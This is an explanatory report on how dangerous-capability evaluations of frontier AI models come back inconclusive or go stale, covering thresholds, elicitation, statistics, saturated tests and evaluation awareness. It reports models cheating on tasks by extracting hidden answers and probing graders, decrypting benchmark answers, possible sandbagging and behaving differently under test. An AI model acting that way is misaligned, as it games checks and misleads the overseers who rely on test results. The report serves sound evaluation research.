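# Handling Inconclusive or Out-of-Date Evaluations of Dangerous AI Capabilities

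## What a capability evaluation can show and what it can leave open

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run some of these tests, but much of the work still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Developers use the results to decide who may use a model, which requests to block, and how strongly to protect its files from theft.

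That arrangement works when a test produces a clear result. Often the result is inconclusive, or it is months old and the model, the tools around it or the wider world has changed since. The developer still has to write something about the danger and decide what to do about it.

### From a threat model to a threshold

Testers start from a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm and by which steps, so that they don't treat every impressive skill as a danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses the image of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible, and the ladder is the money, skill, material and access an actor already has. A state laboratory already has most of what it needs, while an amateur has very little. A model can extend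 the ladder by writing code or troubleshooting an experiment, but it can't supply enriched uranium. The same model may therefore matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another.

A developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, collects the wording of twelve companies' policies and identifies capability thresholds in nine of them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, covers a model that gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could have given. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

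Nobody can test for that directly, since the direct test would be an attack. Testers use stand-ins, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body, describes the common ones:

- In a *relative* assessment, testers compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe enough to release.
- In a *bottleneck* assessment, experts name a skill whose absence stops most attackers, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model can supply it.
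- In a *threat simulation*, people work through a harmless imitation of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

Relative assessments cost less than simulations, so a developer will often run a simulation only when a relative assessment cannot settle the matter. The choice of method affects the result. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-person trial of mid-2025 models in a real laboratory, which found no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work. Both findings can be true, because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying one out, and neither task exactly matches what the threshold describes.

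Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards required at each capability threshold. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), controls on who gets exemptions, bounties for people who find ways around the defences, and security for the model's files. For a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed for a *novel* weapon, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. The policy has paired capability levels with safeguards since its first version in 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, laws including those in California, New York and the European Union have since built on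 such frameworks.

Errors in either direction therefore do harm. If testers miss a capability, the model is released without the protection it needs. If they report a capability the model lacks, or if the safeguards are too broad, legitimate users are hindered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin on cyber requests while it worked to reduce the number of innocent requests its classifiers flag.

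### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability. They can write better prompts, provide tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, allow more computing per question, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task or training it not to refuse. Refusals matter because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and somebody may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal.

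A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to do a task, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because a model that fails under the test's conditions may succeed under others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes evaluation results as a lower bound on a model's ability, not an upper bound. Its best example is a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that feeds it information and lets it act), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

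GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but developers accept the general point. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpted, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the strictest version of the argument, that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about "a testing configuration" if it doesn't describe how the capability was elicited.

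A model's success on a task shows only that it can do that task, provided it had not simply memorised the answers. Concluding that the model could cause harm takes a further argument connecting the task to that harm.

It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that failed attempts are worthless. Barnett and Thiergart themselves grant that for misuse by humans, evaluators need only find what attackers could find, which may be well short of everything the model could ever do. (They doubt that current evaluations manage even this.) And Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's laboratory, works out how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at a rate *p*, which would be too often, or at half that rate, which would be acceptable. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, a tester should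 multiply the odds on the worse hypothesis by

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of one public test set, and *p* at one in a hundred, this comes to about 0.07, so the odds fall roughly fourteenfold, which is real evidence. With *p* at one in a thousand, it comes to 0.77, which should barely change anyone's mind. With *p* at one in a hundred thousand, a tester would need around 460,000 clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones, which are the kind that thresholds tend to concern.

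Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a large set of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign by that team cuts the odds of danger ninefold. But this calculation requires knowing the team's success rate against dangerous models. The testers who got 5% from GPT-4 Turbo had no way to tell how far that result fell below what the model could do.

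*Ruling out* a capability means showing, with stated confidence, that the model is below the threshold. The model's failure on a test can be part of the case, along with evidence that the elicitation was good enough and that the test was a fair stand-in for the capability.

### Five states a hazard can be in

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the field's definition of a hazard as a "Potential source of harm". Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that AI writers often blur this distinction. A model's ability to break into hospital networks is a hazard. The risk also depends on who can reach the model, how well its safeguards hold, how the hospitals defend themselves, and, if the model acts by itself, whether it has any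 tendency to attempt such attacks. A developer can therefore lower the risk without reducing the hazard.

At any date a hazard of this kind is in one of five states. The examples concern an invented model called Heron.

| State | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | A test has demonstrated the capability at the threshold. | In March, Heron broke into a replica of a hospital network without human help. |
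| Ruled out | Testers have shown, with stated confidence, that the model is below the threshold. | Strong red teams, with Heron's refusals trained away, could not get it past the easiest step, and they published their confidence and their reasons. |
| Inconclusive | The result neither shows that the model crosses the threshold nor rules it out. | Heron finished six of nine steps before the testers ran out of time. |
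| Stale | A past result may no longer hold. | Testers ruled the ability out in March, Heron gained new tools in June, and nobody has repeated the test. |
| Never assessed | Nobody has tested this model for this hazard. | Nobody has tried Heron on the control systems of a water plant. |

If the evaluation of a hazard is inconclusive, out of date or missing, the model may or may not pose a latent danger, meaning a harmful capability that it has, or could be brought to show, but that no test has yet demonstrated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly states that gaps in testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous capability exists.

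Writers more often err toward reassurance, describing a hazard as ruled out when the evidence leaves it open. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A reader who remembers only the determination will think the hazard was ruled out. That month's Risk Report argued that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR (2026) responded in the original version of its outside review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR's objection does not imply that the risk is high, only that the conclusion sounded more settled than the evidence was.

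Developers can also acknowledge publicly that a question remains open. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said it was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By November it had determined that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anyone who had taken the lack of proof in the summer to mean that the capability was ruled out would have been corrected about three months later.

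Out-of-date verdicts are harder to spot, because they look just like new ones. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". The rating may well hold for the newer model, but a reader can't tell from that sentence how much of the August argument Anthropic rechecked.

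G42, an Emirati technology company, presumes that some of its models fall below a capability threshold without assessing them for the hazard. It does this when a model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. This is a sensible way to reduce testing, and the presumption will usually be correct. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can score alike on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, risky field, and G42's rule would miss such an improvement.

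One modest remedy is to label open cases separately. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) has reviewers mark evidence as "indeterminate" when it neither supports nor contradicts a claim, so they don't have to force it into a yes or a no.

Researchers disagree about whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that most evaluations lean towards underestimating worst-case risk, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate risk. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different sources of error. The first is mainly about weak elicitation, which hides ability. The second is about how far ability on a test carries over to building an actual weapon, and misjudging that could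 make the risk look either too low or too high.

### The bulletin and its deadline

Sailors have long had a standard form for dangers whose status is uncertain. A hazard bulletin is a dated, recurring notice that lists current hazards and the status of each. AI developers publish nothing called a hazard bulletin, but several documents serve part of the same purpose.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and certain internal ones as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 *Risk Report*, for instance, has a chapter on misalignment with sections on limitations, the overall level of risk and the outlook. The February edition includes headings for changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the previous report. A system card, by contrast, documents one model at its release and has no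 later editions. Outside the developers, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, many of them about how well safeguards hold.

Regulators have also set schedules. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

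A scheduled bulletin comes due whether or not anyone has run a new test. Suppose the last bulletin listed a hazard as inconclusive, and nobody has learned anything more by the time the next one is due. What should the developer write in the new bulletin, and what should it do about the hazard in the meantime?

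## Why an evaluation comes back inconclusive

What to do after an inconclusive evaluation depends partly on why it was inconclusive. If the testers made too few attempts, they can make more. But that won't help if the test has become too easy for the model, if the score depends on a disputed marking rule, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. More testing also can't show whether a model is above or below a threshold that nobody has defined clearly.

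### Too few trials

Suppose testers give a model 50 attempts at a task that stands in for a dangerous capability, and it fails every time. The model may still be able to do the task, because a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would fail all 50 about 60% of the time.

To find out how high the success rate could be, call the true rate *p* and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, testers set aside any value of *p* that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

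(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 50 this comes to about 5.8%. Fifty straight failures therefore exclude success rates above 5.8%, with 95% confidence, and leave everything below that open. Ten failures exclude only rates above 26%, and it takes about 300 to get the bound down to 1%. (Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answers.)

A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. At a rate of 5.8%, it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about half the time, and at least once in 50 attempts 95% of the time. How much this matters depends on how far each failure sets the attacker back. Someone hunting for a software flaw may be able to run thousands of attempts overnight and needs only one to work, while someone growing cells loses days with each mistake.

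The bound also rests on the assumption that the attempts were fair. Fifty attempts with the same bad prompt are mostly evidence about the prompt, and a tight computing budget can stop a model before it finishes, in which case the unfinished attempt is counted as a failure.

Trials with human participants run into the same problem sooner, because each attempt is a person working for weeks. The best example is the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly split people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. The first, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, running without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet.

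The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with safety training but no protocols and nobody to ask. Their tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

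The interval is wide because almost nobody finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. About 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that size. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would have required at least 300 people in each group.

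After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. There were other hints that the language models helped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the language-model group reached the step, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others.

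Both intervals include 1, which means no effect, so the result doesn't show danger. But it doesn't rule danger out, because at the top of the interval for the core sequence, about 15% of novices with a language model would finish, compared with 6.6% without. That increase would alarm someone worried about thousands of would-be attackers.

The trial should still leave people much less worried that mid-2025 models would make novices ten times as successful at this sort of work. But it doesn't show that the models made no difference, which is how readers may interpret "no significant difference."

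It's also unclear how well the result applies outside the trial, where the risk could be higher or lower. Forty percent of the participants with language models never uploaded an image to the model, so more skilled users might have got more help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the trial also supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the steps, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

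### Tests that the models have outgrown

Developers often try to rule a capability out with a task that is much easier than the threshold. If a model can't speed up a piece of code as much as an expert could in a week, it presumably can't replace a researcher. But a model that passes the easy task may or may not be able to do the hard job, so once models start passing, the test stops providing evidence either way. A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum, or so far beyond the pass mark, that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

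This happened in February 2026 to Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6's AI research ability. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In one test, the model had to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip, to run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also passed most of the other tests in the suite, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that these tests were no longer useful for ruling out the capability.

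Anthropic fell back on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, for which it had set no pass mark in advance. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could more likely than not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16, and mainly on that basis determined that the model had not crossed the threshold.

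Surveying people who use a model every day can be useful because they notice failings that a short test can't pick up. Several people in Anthropic's survey said the model worked quickly but struggled to revise its plans or keep track of a large codebase. But 16 people is a small sample, and the way Anthropic ran the survey made the result look more certain than it was.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and their answers would still have counted as evidence against the capability. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied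 more risk. METR saw no sign that anyone had pressed them hard to change their minds, but it had only summaries of those conversations. One of the five never gave a direct answer to the question, so the phrase "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, so its agreement doesn't show that the survey was sound. That evidence included METR's own measurements of the model and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

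Anthropic had admitted that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and it prepared a report on sabotage risks as though this one might already have done so.

Saturation affected cyber and biology tests as well. With 30 tries at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said it could no longer use its existing cyber tests to track progress. In biology, the model was Anthropic's first to pass the lower marks on all six short computational tasks in a set. Saturation also caused Anthropic's drop in confidence that August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less sure of its judgement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

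Anthropic has said that it may build harder tests, which is the obvious remedy. But a test of month-long research projects is slow to build and run, and testers who want a human baseline need experts to attempt the same projects. A developer that releases a new model every couple of months could easily find that its latest model is too capable for the new test by the time the test is ready. Anthropic expects to rely more on expert judgement, which has the same difficulties as the survey.

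### Results that depend on the scoring rule

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

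METR got three very different answers because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work.

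| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks like either an ordinary release or an enormous leap, depending on which of these rules is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

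None of the rules is obviously right, because METR wanted to know whether the model could have done the task without cheating, and an attempt in which it cheated doesn't settle that. Counting the attempt as a failure underestimates a model that didn't need to cheat, while counting it as a success may credit the model with work it couldn't do. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are needed to estimate a long horizon precisely. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate rules out very little.

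METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so another tester using slightly different prompts might have got different figures.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion was probably right. But an argument from the trend is weakest for a model that departs from it, and spotting such a model is one of the main reasons to run the test. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reported making no changes to its conclusions as a result, but cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

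Models from more than one company cheat in this way. Opus 4.6 used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, and Anthropic caught this partly by having another Claude model compare results across tests. A developer that doesn't look for cheating will get a single number without knowing that it depends on a scoring rule.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses *sandbagging* to mean underperforming on a capability test to seem less dangerous. A model needs some awareness of the test to sandbag strategically, but it could also recognise a test and still try as hard as it would anywhere else.

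Recognising a test can even raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but instead worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers.

Sandbagging is the more worrying possibility when testers want to rule a capability out, since it would produce the failures they hope to see. A model might hold back to avoid the stronger safeguards that a high score would bring. To look for signs of this, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. Researchers checked the transcripts it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic then compared versions of Opus 4.6 saved at different points in training, reasoning that a model that had learned to hold back would start doing worse at something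 it used to do well.

Eight of around 200 tasks showed a clear drop. Anthropic could explain six of them, for instance by refusals that disappeared in a version of the model trained not to refuse. The other two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had no clear explanation for them, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging by a model that never put its intention into words "could easily go undetected" by a check like this.

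The February 2026 Risk Report calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge in Anthropic's alignment assessments, which look for harmful tendencies in a model. If a model can reliably tell a test from real use and acts differently in the two, its test results don't show how it will behave in real use. Anthropic tried to make its scenarios more realistic, and it reran most of its important evaluations while suppressing the internal activity that seems to represent the thought "this is a test". It judged the problem adequately managed for the time being but expected it to remain significant. A separate test measured whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but Anthropic elicited so little of this ability that it put no confidence in the result.

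METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how reliably it would catch a real problem. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

This may apply less to tests of dangerous *capabilities*. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. The February Risk Report argues that a model inclined towards sabotage has a clearer reason to hide that inclination than a model that is good at virology has to hide that skill. That seems right, and it's a reason not to discount every capability test that a model fails. But the argument gets weaker as models learn more about how developers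 use the results, because any model trying to avoid extra safeguards would have a reason to hide its skill at virology too.

Test awareness seems to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found signs that test awareness had shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. For three earlier models the figures were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of what those choices were, so a reader can't tell whether awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because a tester who knew the size of the effect could correct for it, but the percentage alone only lowers confidence in the result.

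Some of the usual signs of danger could also become harder to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might become *more* concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

Anthropic also concedes that, under time pressure, its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. But some of the evidence for that conclusion came from evaluations, which makes the reasoning a bit circular. A reviewer who saw only the published results could not check Anthropic's judgment, and outside reviewers often see little more than that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"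 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the August edition as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

An accurate evaluation can still be inconclusive if nobody knows what score would indicate danger. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a set of questions for Anthropic about the unusual biology that someone might need to design a new biological agent. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic treated the test as only a weak signal because it didn't know what score would correspond to real help with a novel weapon. It also said it had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and what they would need, partly because it lacks access to some of the relevant information.

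Comparing each new model with the last one is a natural way to cope with this, but Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the method. If each model is only slightly more capable than an acceptable predecessor, a developer can eventually build a dangerous model without ever seeing an increase large enough to cause alarm.

The same complaint came up in November 2026 over Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model to produce research reports, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the next biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the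 threshold.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about AI research, partly over measurement. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but Mowshowitz thought it meant Anthropic couldn't be confident that the acceleration was below the level of concern. If that level is a doubling, as Anthropic's August judgement suggests, an estimate of 1.9 that might be 3 doesn't settle whether the acceleration has reached it.

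A threshold can also be clearly defined but set in the wrong place. METR made this objection to the threshold Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6, which required *full* automation of a researcher's job. AI systems could do all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction, and this might speed up progress enormously without meeting the threshold. A developer could then correctly conclude that its model falls below the threshold and still have shown very little about how dangerous the model is.

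An evaluation can also be inconclusive because there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful". If the threshold were a fivefold improvement, Hong and colleagues' trial would come close to ruling out meaningful help from mid-2025 models to the people they tested, but if it were 1.5-fold, the trial would not settle the question.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a test does have a clear pass mark and the model fails it. How much this lowers the probability that the model has the dangerous capability depends on two numbers. The *prior* is the probability, before anyone sees the result, that the model has the capability. The *sensitivity* of the test is the probability that a model with the capability would pass it.

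Let the prior be *π* and the sensitivity *s*, and assume for simplicity that a model without the capability always fails. A failure can then come about in two ways. Either the model has the capability and the test missed it, with probability *π*(1 − *s*), or the model lacks the capability, with probability 1 − *π*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the first by the total:

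P(capable, given a failure) = *π*(1 − *s*) / (*π*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *π*)

With a prior of 20% and a sensitivity of 80%, the probability that a model has the capability despite failing the test is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%, roughly a quarter of the prior. With the same prior and a sensitivity of 20%, it is 0.16 / 0.96, or about 16.7%, so the developer knows barely more than before the test.

Most of the problems described above lower a test's sensitivity or prevent testers from knowing what it is. Sensitivity depends directly on the number of attempts. If a dangerous model would succeed in 3% of attempts, then 50 attempts would catch it about 78% of the time, and seven attempts only about 19%. These figures are close to those in the two cases just worked out. For the laboratory trial, someone who began with a 20% belief that the models doubled a novice's odds of success, and an 80% belief that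 they did nothing, should still have given the doubling a chance of about 14% after learning that the difference was not significant.

Sandbagging does more damage, because it can bring sensitivity close to zero for the models that testers most need to catch. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since a model that held back the first time would presumably do so again. If the testers think the sensitivity is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, they should use the average, 50%, which leaves a probability of about 11% that the model has the capability.

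When the test is this weak, most of the final answer comes from the prior. This is roughly what happened when METR judged Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, relying mostly on general trends and experience from outside the test. This is fine if the developer explains where the prior came from. A developer that reports only "the model did not pass" leaves the reader to guess both the prior and how strong the test was.

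## How a past result loses its value

When a model fails a fairly sensitive test, the probability that it has the dangerous capability might fall from 20% to 4.8%, as in the example above. That figure holds on the day of the test, but six months later the developer may have retrained the model, users may have found better ways to run it, and the people who might misuse it may have changed.

### Changes to the model, its use and the world

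| What changes | Typical causes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An update by the developer, or fine-tuning by anyone able to train it further | In May, Heron's developer retrains it to write better code and keeps the name. |
| The way people use it | New tools, better scaffolding, larger computing budgets | In June, a hobbyist publishes software that lets several copies of Heron work together. |
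| The world | New attackers, weaker or stronger defences | In July, a criminal group starts selling the steps of an attack that Heron can't do. |

Only a change to the model alters its *weights*, the numbers set in training that make up the model's files. The developer usually makes this change and so knows about it, but outsiders may not if the name stays the same. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Anyone relying on the earlier version's results would have underestimated the newer one, which had the same name.

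People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Project Naptime did this for GPT-4 Turbo with better scaffolding.

A result can go out of date because the world changes, even if nobody improves the model or the methods. Suppose Heron can still finish only six of the nine steps in an attack on a hospital, and most criminals can't do the other three. Once a gang sells those three steps as a service, criminals can use Heron to complete the attack. The hospital might also fix the flaw that Heron relied on, in which case the old result would overstate the risk.

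The spread of similar models is another change in the world. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to five months earlier on its narrow cyber tasks, whereas in 2025 they had trailed by six to ten months. A developer that puts a capable model behind strict access controls may therefore be buying only a few months of protection. (AISI allowed each attempt a fairly small computing budget, however, and the gap could be wider with a larger one.)

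### How much a larger budget reveals

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Evaluators normally cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. AISI had been using a cap of 2.5 million tokens to estimate progress on its cyber tasks. It already had reason to doubt that this was enough, because *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its study with the security firm Irregular, had found higher success rates when models could use more tokens.

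AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a 2026 experiment in which AISI raised the budget on each task and tracked how performance changed. The cyber part used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It could submit more than one answer and received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded.

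The models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and some of those took as many as 50 million. All ten models were still improving at the cap by McFadyen and colleagues' measure, so even the 50-million-token results are lower bounds on what the models could do.

AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is like METR's 50% horizon but requires an 80% success rate. At the frontier, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the budget also affected how fast the field seemed to be moving.

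The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI described its cyber suite in May 2026, the longest task would have taken a person 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task in the suite. But it would be hard to attribute a sevenfold increase to that uncertainty alone.

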